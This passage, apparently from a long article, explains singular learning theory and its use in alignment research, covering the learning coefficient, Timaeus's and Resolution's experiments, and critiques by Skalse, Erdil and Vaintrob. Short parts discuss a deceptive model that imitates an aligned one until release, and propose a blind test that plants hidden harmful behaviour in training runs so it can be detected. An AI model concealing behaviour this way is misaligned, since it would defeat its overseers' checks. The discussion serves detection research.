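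Most of these stages are hard to see in the loss curve. Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out small bumps in the curve at some of them. Murfet agreed, but said that interpreting the bumps without the other measurements would feel like "tea leaf reading". Preliminary results for GPT-2 Small, which has 160 million parameters by Murfet's count, showed similar stages.

This is the most direct test of the agenda's hypothesis, and the results support part of it. Structure does form in stages, and changes in the LLC help to find them. But the experiment followed SGD, so it did not show that the stages are Bayesian phase transitions, and Murfet acknowledged that there was no rigorous justification for going from one to the other. A handful of stages is also not enough to show what share of a network's structure forms suddenly, which is the subject of the "too infrequent" and "too frequent" objections.

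Murfet attributes the smooth loss curves of large models to their learning many things at once. While one part of the network forms a new circuit, another may be memorising the names of US presidents, and the total loss keeps falling steadily. Transitions would then be local, and finding them would require a local measurement.

Hoogland and colleagues refined the local learning coefficient (LLC) in two ways, as Hoogland explained to Filan. They freeze all the weights except those in one component, so that the estimate describes only that component, and they can also evaluate the loss on a different dataset from the one used in training. They applied both refinements to attention heads, the components that pass information from earlier positions in a text to later ones, in two-layer transformers.

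Heads with different jobs had differently shaped LLC curves over training, and Hoogland's team could sort the heads into types automatically from the curves alone. The types included induction heads, heads that attend to the previous token (a word or piece of a word), and "multigram" heads, which memorise common sequences with or without gaps. A head's LLC rose with the number of such sequences it had memorised. When the team measured the loss on code, the LLCs of the induction heads, which had been similar on ordinary text, jumped and separated. One of these heads specialised in syntax and punctuation.

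The curves also led the team to a circuit it had not known about. Partway through training, a version of the LLC that compares the network with a simpler one-layer model began to fall in the first layer while it was still rising in the second. This suggested that memorised sequences were moving between layers, and the team confirmed it in a few cases. Heads in the two layers had also begun to work together on nested brackets and quotation marks, where the network must close the inner pair before the outer one. The researchers established this by disabling heads and connections and checking which predictions got worse. They had used the LLC to decide where to look, but the evidence for the circuit came from standard methods, and Hoogland thought other techniques could probably have sorted the heads too.

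These results count against the "too large" objection, at least in small networks, because much of the change was confined to particular heads. The results hold whether or not the changes are phase transitions.

### From watching structure to choosing data

By late 2024, Hoogland was describing developmental interpretability as one part of a broader programme. The other part studies how the geometry around a single snapshot of a network depends on the data. This needs the sampling tools but no assumption about how the structure formed, and most of the later results are of this kind.

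The loss kernel is a simple example. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) perturb a network's parameters in ways that keep the overall loss low, and record how the loss on each input changes. The kernel is the table of covariances between the losses on each pair of inputs. If two inputs rely on the same parts of the network, their losses should tend to rise and fall together. On an artificial problem that combined several tasks, the kernel separated the inputs by task. On Inception-v1, an image classifier, the kernel for 10,000 ImageNet pictures had blocks that resembled the dataset's hierarchy of categories.

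Susceptibilities add information about which component is responsible. For an attention head C and a token y that follows a text x, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where φ is the extra loss from varying only the weights of C, ℓ is the loss on that one prediction and L is the average loss. The covariance is over samples drawn near the trained network. Up to a constant, χ gives the rate at which the average of φ would change if the data contained slightly more examples of y after x. The name comes from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly it responds to a small magnetic field.

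Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. The tokens came in equal numbers from 13 kinds of text, including code, legal documents and scientific papers. Each token has one susceptibility per attention head, and tokens with similar susceptibilities form clusters. Gordon and colleagues found 510 clusters they could interpret, including one of words that introduce a logical conclusion, such as "thus" and "therefore". Asterisks that mean multiplication and asterisks that mark emphasis fall into different clusters, so the clusters depend on more than the character itself.

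About half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders, a more common interpretability tool, had found in the larger Pythia-70M. This agreement suggests that both methods detect real structure, but the unmatched clusters may be structure that autoencoders miss or artefacts of the clustering. The clusters stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

Wang and Murfet use the same quantities in reverse. If dh is a small change in the mixture of training data and dμ is the resulting change in a set of structural measurements, then to a first approximation

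dμ = χ·dh,

where χ is now a matrix of susceptibilities. To get a desired dμ, they compute dh = χ†·dμ, where χ† is the pseudoinverse, which picks the smallest suitable change in the data. They call this patterning. In a language model with three million parameters, it identified the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit. Giving those tokens more weight made the circuit form earlier, and giving them less weight delayed it or prevented it from forming.

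Their other main experiment tests SLT's central prediction as well as the tools. Transformers learned to classify strings of brackets, and two algorithms classified the training data perfectly. One checked that the brackets were properly nested, and the other checked only that there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. When two solutions have the same loss, the Bayesian odds favouring the one with the lower LLC grow roughly as n^Δλ, where n is the number of data points and Δλ is the difference between the LLCs. With a million data points, a difference of just 0.5 gives odds of about 1,000 to 1.

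Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training examples that would raise the LLC of the algorithm they did not want. The most useful examples were strings that were almost nested or almost equal in number. Retraining on adjusted data changed the proportion of networks that learned each algorithm.

This is some of the better evidence that the LLC affects what SGD learns, because Wang and Murfet used the theory to decide how to change the data and then observed the outcome. But the new data also changed every gradient during training, so the effect may not have come from the Bayesian preference for a low LLC. Wang and Murfet describe the match between SGD and Bayesian learning as a hypothesis that their experiments support.

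### Timaeus and Resolution

The programme's stated purpose changed in the same direction as its experiments. In 2023 it mainly aimed to detect dangerous structures as they formed. *SLT for AI Safety* (2025) instead presents alignment as "data engineering". Its reasoning is that developers shape a model's values mostly by choosing its training data, and the theory is supposed to help them choose it.

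Timaeus grew over the same period. By its own account of 2024, which Murfet shared, it had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters. Murfet gave up a tenured post to become its director of research. In January 2026 Timaeus had hubs in Berkeley, Melbourne and London and was hiring engineers and scientists.

In June 2026 Timaeus's leaders joined researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute to found a larger nonprofit. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads its research. The founders launched it as Sequent and renamed it Resolution two weeks later, after learning of a startup called Sequent, as Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*. According to Resolution's *Sequent scale and automation*, the founding team includes Murfet, Hoogland and van Wingerden, and other Timaeus researchers are joining them. The founders did not announce whether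 Timaeus would continue separately.

In July, Resolution received a grant of up to $160 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, whose head called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (quoted in Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment*, 2026). Of this, $108 million is guaranteed and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The guaranteed part is about 760 times the grant that started Timaeus, but SLT now shares it with several other approaches, including game theory and methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

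The founders of Resolution also give SLT a more limited role than the 2023 agenda did. They expect it might identify the "knobs" of training, meaning when and where to intervene to influence a model's behaviour. They write that the settings for these knobs would have to come from other research.

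## The dispute over what the theory offers alignment

### The proponents' case

In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) compares today's AI developers to the engineers who improved steam engines by trial and error before anyone understood heat. After a boiler explosion at Norwich killed ten people in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. Hoogland likens guardrails and capability tests to these measures, and sees SLT as a start on the theory AI still lacks.

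The argument for SLT starts from the idea that alignment is data engineering. Developers call it pretraining when they train a network to predict internet text, and instruction tuning when they train it to predict examples of helpful answers. Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker for mathematics produces models that reason, and reinforcement learning with human preferences produces models that people like to talk to. Hoogland therefore sees alignment methods as ordinary training methods with different data. The data determine which structures form inside the network, and those structures determine how it behaves after release.

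Both steps can go wrong without any sign in the loss. Two networks can reach the same loss with different algorithms, or behave identically on the training data and differently afterwards. Hoogland worries most about a deceptive model that imitates an aligned one until after release. The geometry around the trained parameters may differ even when loss and behaviour do not. If researchers could read a network's structure from this geometry, they could tell the two models apart. If they also knew how data shape the geometry, they could choose data that favour the aligned one. Timaeus has taken first steps by studying induction circuits, but this work is still far from detecting deception.

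Commenting on the 2023 agenda of Hoogland and colleagues, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that it had understated the case for studying phase transitions. He argued that a model changes slowly between transitions, so outside observers can extrapolate its behaviour. They lose this ability at a transition, so safety depends most on detecting transitions. This argument holds even if most of a network's structure forms gradually, but it requires transitions to be detected early enough. When another reader asked about this, Murfet replied that training and test performance lag behind transitions. In the toy model of superposition, λ had moved earlier, but Murfet did not know whether it would move early enough in general.

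### Does a low λ mean a simple function?

Skalse argued broadly against the theory in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, posted in November 2023. A polynomial of degree 500,000 that fits 50,000 data points will probably do badly on new ones, but a neural network with 500,000 parameters does well after training on 50,000 images of handwritten digits. Skalse argued that redundant parameters cannot explain the difference, because such a network can often fit the training images and random labels on the test images at the same time. The network can therefore represent solutions that do badly on new images, but training avoids them.

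Skalse accepts that a Bayesian learner with enough data prefers a low λ, but denies that a low λ has to mean a simple function. The post's counterexample is a model with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

Both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit the single data point (1, 1) perfectly. The constant is the natural guess, but Skalse argued that x⁴ has the lower λ because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged.

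The calculation does not support this. If data at many values of x determine the true function, each of the five coefficients must take its correct value, and each contributes 1/2 to λ, whether it is one parameter or a product of five. So λ is 5/2 for both functions, and the comparison depends on the multiplicity m. A product of k parameters equals zero on k surfaces that cross, but equals one on a smooth surface. This makes m 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, so the theory slightly favours the constant. If the only data point is (1, 1), the theory favours neither function, because changing θ₁ always changes f(1), which makes the minimum-loss set smooth and λ equal to 1/2 everywhere on it.

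Skalse's general claim still holds, because the smaller model f(x) = a + (1 − b³)x⁴ has the property that the polynomial lacks. If the truth is x⁴, the loss near a = b = 0 behaves like a² + b⁶, so λ is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. If the truth is the constant 1, the loss is quadratic in both parameters, so λ is 1.

Murfet was unsure which function had the lower λ in Skalse's polynomial, but agreed that some model would behave as Skalse wanted. Murfet sees no contradiction in this, because λ measures complexity relative to a model. By the volume law, each halving of the loss tolerance leaves a fraction 2^(−λ) of the volume, so λ is the number of bits needed to make a nearly correct parameter setting twice as accurate. Kolmogorov complexity, the usual absolute measure, is the length of the shortest program that computes the function. A function with a short program can therefore still have a high λ in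 some models.

Skalse had also written that SLT ignores both the prior and the parameter-function map, the rule that assigns a function to each parameter setting. Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that λ depends on the data distribution, the prior and the map, and that it affects generalisation through the λ/n term in the expected Bayesian error. For Skalse's polynomial that term is 2.5/n, the same as for an ordinary quartic with five free coefficients, so the ten extra parameters do not increase the error to leading order. But the formula holds only when n is large, and Skalse was asking about small datasets, for which the choice among functions that fit equally well still matters.

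Skalse's own explanation has two parts. First, a random setting of a network's parameters produces a function f with probability roughly 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is its Kolmogorov complexity. A function whose shortest program is ten bits shorter would turn up about a thousand times as often. Second, SGD behaves roughly like a random choice among the settings that fit the training data. One reader objected that the mathematics behind the first part sets only an upper limit on the probability, and that the same limit applies to polynomials. If so, Skalse still had to explain why so many simple functions come close to the limit in neural networks.

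Another reader gave a reason to expect λ to track simplicity in networks. If a network with three hidden units generates the data and the learner has four, the spare unit can vary in ways that do not affect the output, so λ is lower than if fitting the data required all four. Skalse replied that this assumes small networks describe the world well, which is part of what needs explaining.

Murfet then argued that SLT comes close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all, if one grants its assumptions about large n and Bayesian learning, but does not explain why neural networks in particular generalise on real data. Skalse replied, "I could not have described it better myself". Murfet had met people at the 2023 Berkeley meeting who thought SLT had explained this too, and conceded that the expository posts did too little to prevent the misunderstanding. At that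 point, Murfet valued the theory for understanding phase transitions and emergent structure, and Skalse agreed that it could help there.

### Two missing pieces

In a late 2024 review, the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy called the agenda of Hoogland and colleagues one of the most interesting in alignment, but would have centred it on generalisation rather than phase transitions. Developers need to know when a safety method that works in training will still work afterwards. A general enough theory might also help infer people's values from their behaviour, if human learning generalises in a similar way.

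Kosoy thought SLT lacked a link between ideal Bayesian inference and SGD or some other practical algorithm. Kosoy suggested looking for a geometric quantity that controls how long a sampler takes to reach the Bayesian distribution, much as λ controls how many data points learning needs. Kosoy and Skalse both thought SLT also lacked an account of what distinguishes neural architectures from arbitrary singular models.

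*Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) avoids the first gap by bounding the generalisation gap in terms of the local λ for all parameter settings in a neighbourhood at once. The bound therefore applies whether SGD or a Bayesian sampler produced the setting. A companion theorem relates λ to the number of directions in which the loss curves. This theorem requires an analytic loss, and the experiments with ReLU networks did not clearly support it.

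*A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (Watanabe, 2026) addresses the second gap by comparing training only a network's output layer with training its hidden layer too. With 100 inputs, 10,000 hidden units, 100 outputs and n data points, the expected error is about 500,000/n when only the output layer is trained. It is at most about 13,700/n when both layers are trained, even though that doubles the number of trainable parameters. The difference comes from singularities, which only the fully trained network has. This advantage of learning internal features grows with width. But the task is to learn the zero function from noisy data, with far more data points than hidden units, and explaining why transformers suit language is much harder.

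### What counting leaves out

Ege Erdil doubted in 2023 that the theory was needed. In *My impression of singular learning theory*, Erdil treats parameters as numbers with finitely many digits, as computers do. The complexity of a function is then the negative logarithm of the share of parameter settings that produce it. If SGD settles into the Gibbs distribution, the probability of a function is proportional to that share times a factor that penalises loss. It follows, without any algebraic geometry, that a function that a million settings produce is 1,000 times as likely as an equally accurate one that a thousand settings produce.

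One reply was that the count depends on details of the number format, which makes it harder to calculate than a volume. Another was that counting settings per function cannot show why training should end near the crossing in the a·b·x network, because every minimum-loss setting there gives the same function. Erdil answered that the crossing regains its advantage if one groups nearly identical functions, but conceded that an analysis at one fixed scale does not show how the advantage changes with the scale. Erdil could not see what this change predicted about real networks. If smoothness were essential to generalisation, Erdil argued, networks should have become worse as engineers moved to less precise number formats, and Erdil doubted that this prediction would have been right.

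Counting can also give bad predictions. Erdil used it to derive an optimal learning rate for a language model of about 2NB/D, where N is the number of parameters, B the number of tokens per batch and D the number of training tokens. With a billion parameters, a million tokens per batch and 20 billion training tokens, the formula gives 100,000, whereas practitioners use rates far below one. Erdil called this "a pretty bad prediction" and concluded that the theoretical model left out something important.

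SLT predicts that the difference between two regions' complexity penalties grows with the amount of data, whereas the difference between two counts at a fixed precision stays the same. In the earlier example of regions with λ = 10 and λ = 50, the difference in penalties is 40·log n, which is about 276 at a thousand data points and 553 at a million.

### Singularities at realistic amounts of data

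In two posts, Dmitry Vaintrob examines whether real networks follow that log n law. He considers Timaeus's measurements sound and useful and agrees that free energy governs how Bayesian learners generalise, but he disputes that singularities explain the measurements.

One reason, given in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, is that exact singularities are fragile. Adding a tiny quadratic term, say 10⁻⁶x², to the loss x⁴ changes the true λ from 1/4 to 1/2, but the new term dominates only at losses below about 10⁻¹². An estimate from a million data points would still be near 1/4, which is right for the landscape at that scale but wrong in the limit of infinite data. The example can also count in SLT's favour, because the idealised loss x⁴ gives the right answer over the whole practical range. That argument depends on whether real networks resemble some singular model this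 closely.

Vaintrob's post has two cases in which they apparently do not. The first is approximating a large weight matrix by a product of two thinner ones. SLT gives a clean answer if some of the matrix's singular values (the strengths of its independent directions, unrelated to SLT's singularities) are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. But in trained networks most of them shrink gradually, with the i-th roughly proportional to i^(−α) for α between 0.3 and 0.5. If α is 0.4, the 101st value is only 0.4% smaller than the 100th, so there is no natural cutoff.

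The second case is modular addition, the task in Hoogland's grokking experiments. Mean field theory, a method from physics for systems with many parts, treats each neuron's weights as a random draw from one shared distribution. The main term of the free energy is then a numerical integral over that distribution, whereas λ is always a rational number. Experiments confirmed the mean field prediction.

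The singularity is real in the 256-weight network from *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, which has 128 tanh units. The post's value of 64 for λ comes from setting the 128 outgoing weights to zero, at a cost of 1/2 each, but this is only an upper bound. Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student in Melbourne who works on SLT, pointed out that the true value is much lower. Watanabe told Vaintrob the same by email, and Vaintrob accepted the correction. For one input, one output and H hidden units, Watanabe gives

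λ = (H + h² + h)/(4h + 2),

where h is √H rounded down. With H = 128, h is 11 and λ is about 5.65. (Watanabe's inputs are uniform and Vaintrob's are Gaussian, but the same combinations of weights must vanish in both cases, so λ should be the same.)

The value is so low because the incoming weights can shrink too. The network's output is a series in odd powers of x, and the coefficient of each power contains the incoming weights raised to that power. When the incoming weights are small, the higher coefficients almost disappear and only the first few have to cancel. Shrinking all 128 incoming weights to n^(−t) adds 128t to λ. The total is smallest at t ≈ 0.022, where half of the 5.65 comes from the shrinking and half from the cancelling.

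Vaintrob maintained that the correction does not solve the basic problem, and rough arithmetic supports him. If the square-of-log-n curve from the post's sampling experiment reached 64 at 10⁸⁰ data points, about the number of atoms in the visible universe, it would reach 5.65 at about 10²⁴, still far more than the tens of trillions of tokens in the largest training sets. The value of t also supports him, because even at a trillion data points n^(−0.022) is only about a half, so the incoming weights have barely begun to shrink.

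Gerraty also objected to Vaintrob's claim that the choice of activation function makes no real difference. In linear networks, and in some ReLU networks, λ does not grow with width, so the data needed to reach it may not grow either. Vaintrob agreed about linear networks, which the post had partly exempted.

Murfet told Skalse in 2023 that only experiments could show whether formulas for infinite data apply in practice. The formulas had worked surprisingly well on small datasets in the toy model of superposition, but Murfet considered the question open for language models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) compares SGLD estimates with exact values in very small networks, and the estimates were too low in every configuration. With quadratic activations, the error was 9.7% for one layer and 75.2% for five. So the estimate can be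 far from λ even in a low-dimensional parameter space, and a theorem about λ does not automatically apply to Timaeus's estimates.

### What would settle it

Erdil, Vaintrob and the proponents of SLT make different predictions about how the estimated λ changes with log n. If a singularity controls learning, the estimate levels off at the true λ. If only a fixed count of settings mattered, it would fall to zero once the data could distinguish individual settings. Vaintrob expects it to keep rising over any realistic range, and reports that estimates do not level off in the cases that matter. Measurements on language models of several sizes would show how general this is.

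Testing Skalse's disagreement with the proponents would require a task with two solutions that fit the training data equally well, one with the lower λ and the other with the shorter program. The solution that networks usually learn would show which measure matters more. Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment comes close, because they deliberately raised the λ of one algorithm, but they did not compare λ with program length. Skalse and Hoogland also disagree about architecture. Hoogland considers data more important than architecture because different architectures often learn similar representations from the same data. Skalse thinks differences between architectures could affect whether a model becomes goal-directed. Training several architectures on identical data and comparing their behaviour in unfamiliar situations would test this.

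To address Kosoy's first missing piece, researchers could take a problem in which the Bayesian distribution should switch from one solution to another at a known number of data points, then train many networks with SGD on datasets just below and just above that size. If the networks switch at the same point, Bayesian theory is a good guide to SGD for that problem, even without a proof.

The alignment case needs a blind test. One team would plant a hidden harmful behaviour in some training runs but not others, and a second team would try to identify those runs from the geometry alone. Wentworth's argument matters in practice if the second team can identify them before ordinary behavioural tests do. If the geometry changes only when the behaviour does, it could still help explain what went wrong, but it would come too late as a warning.
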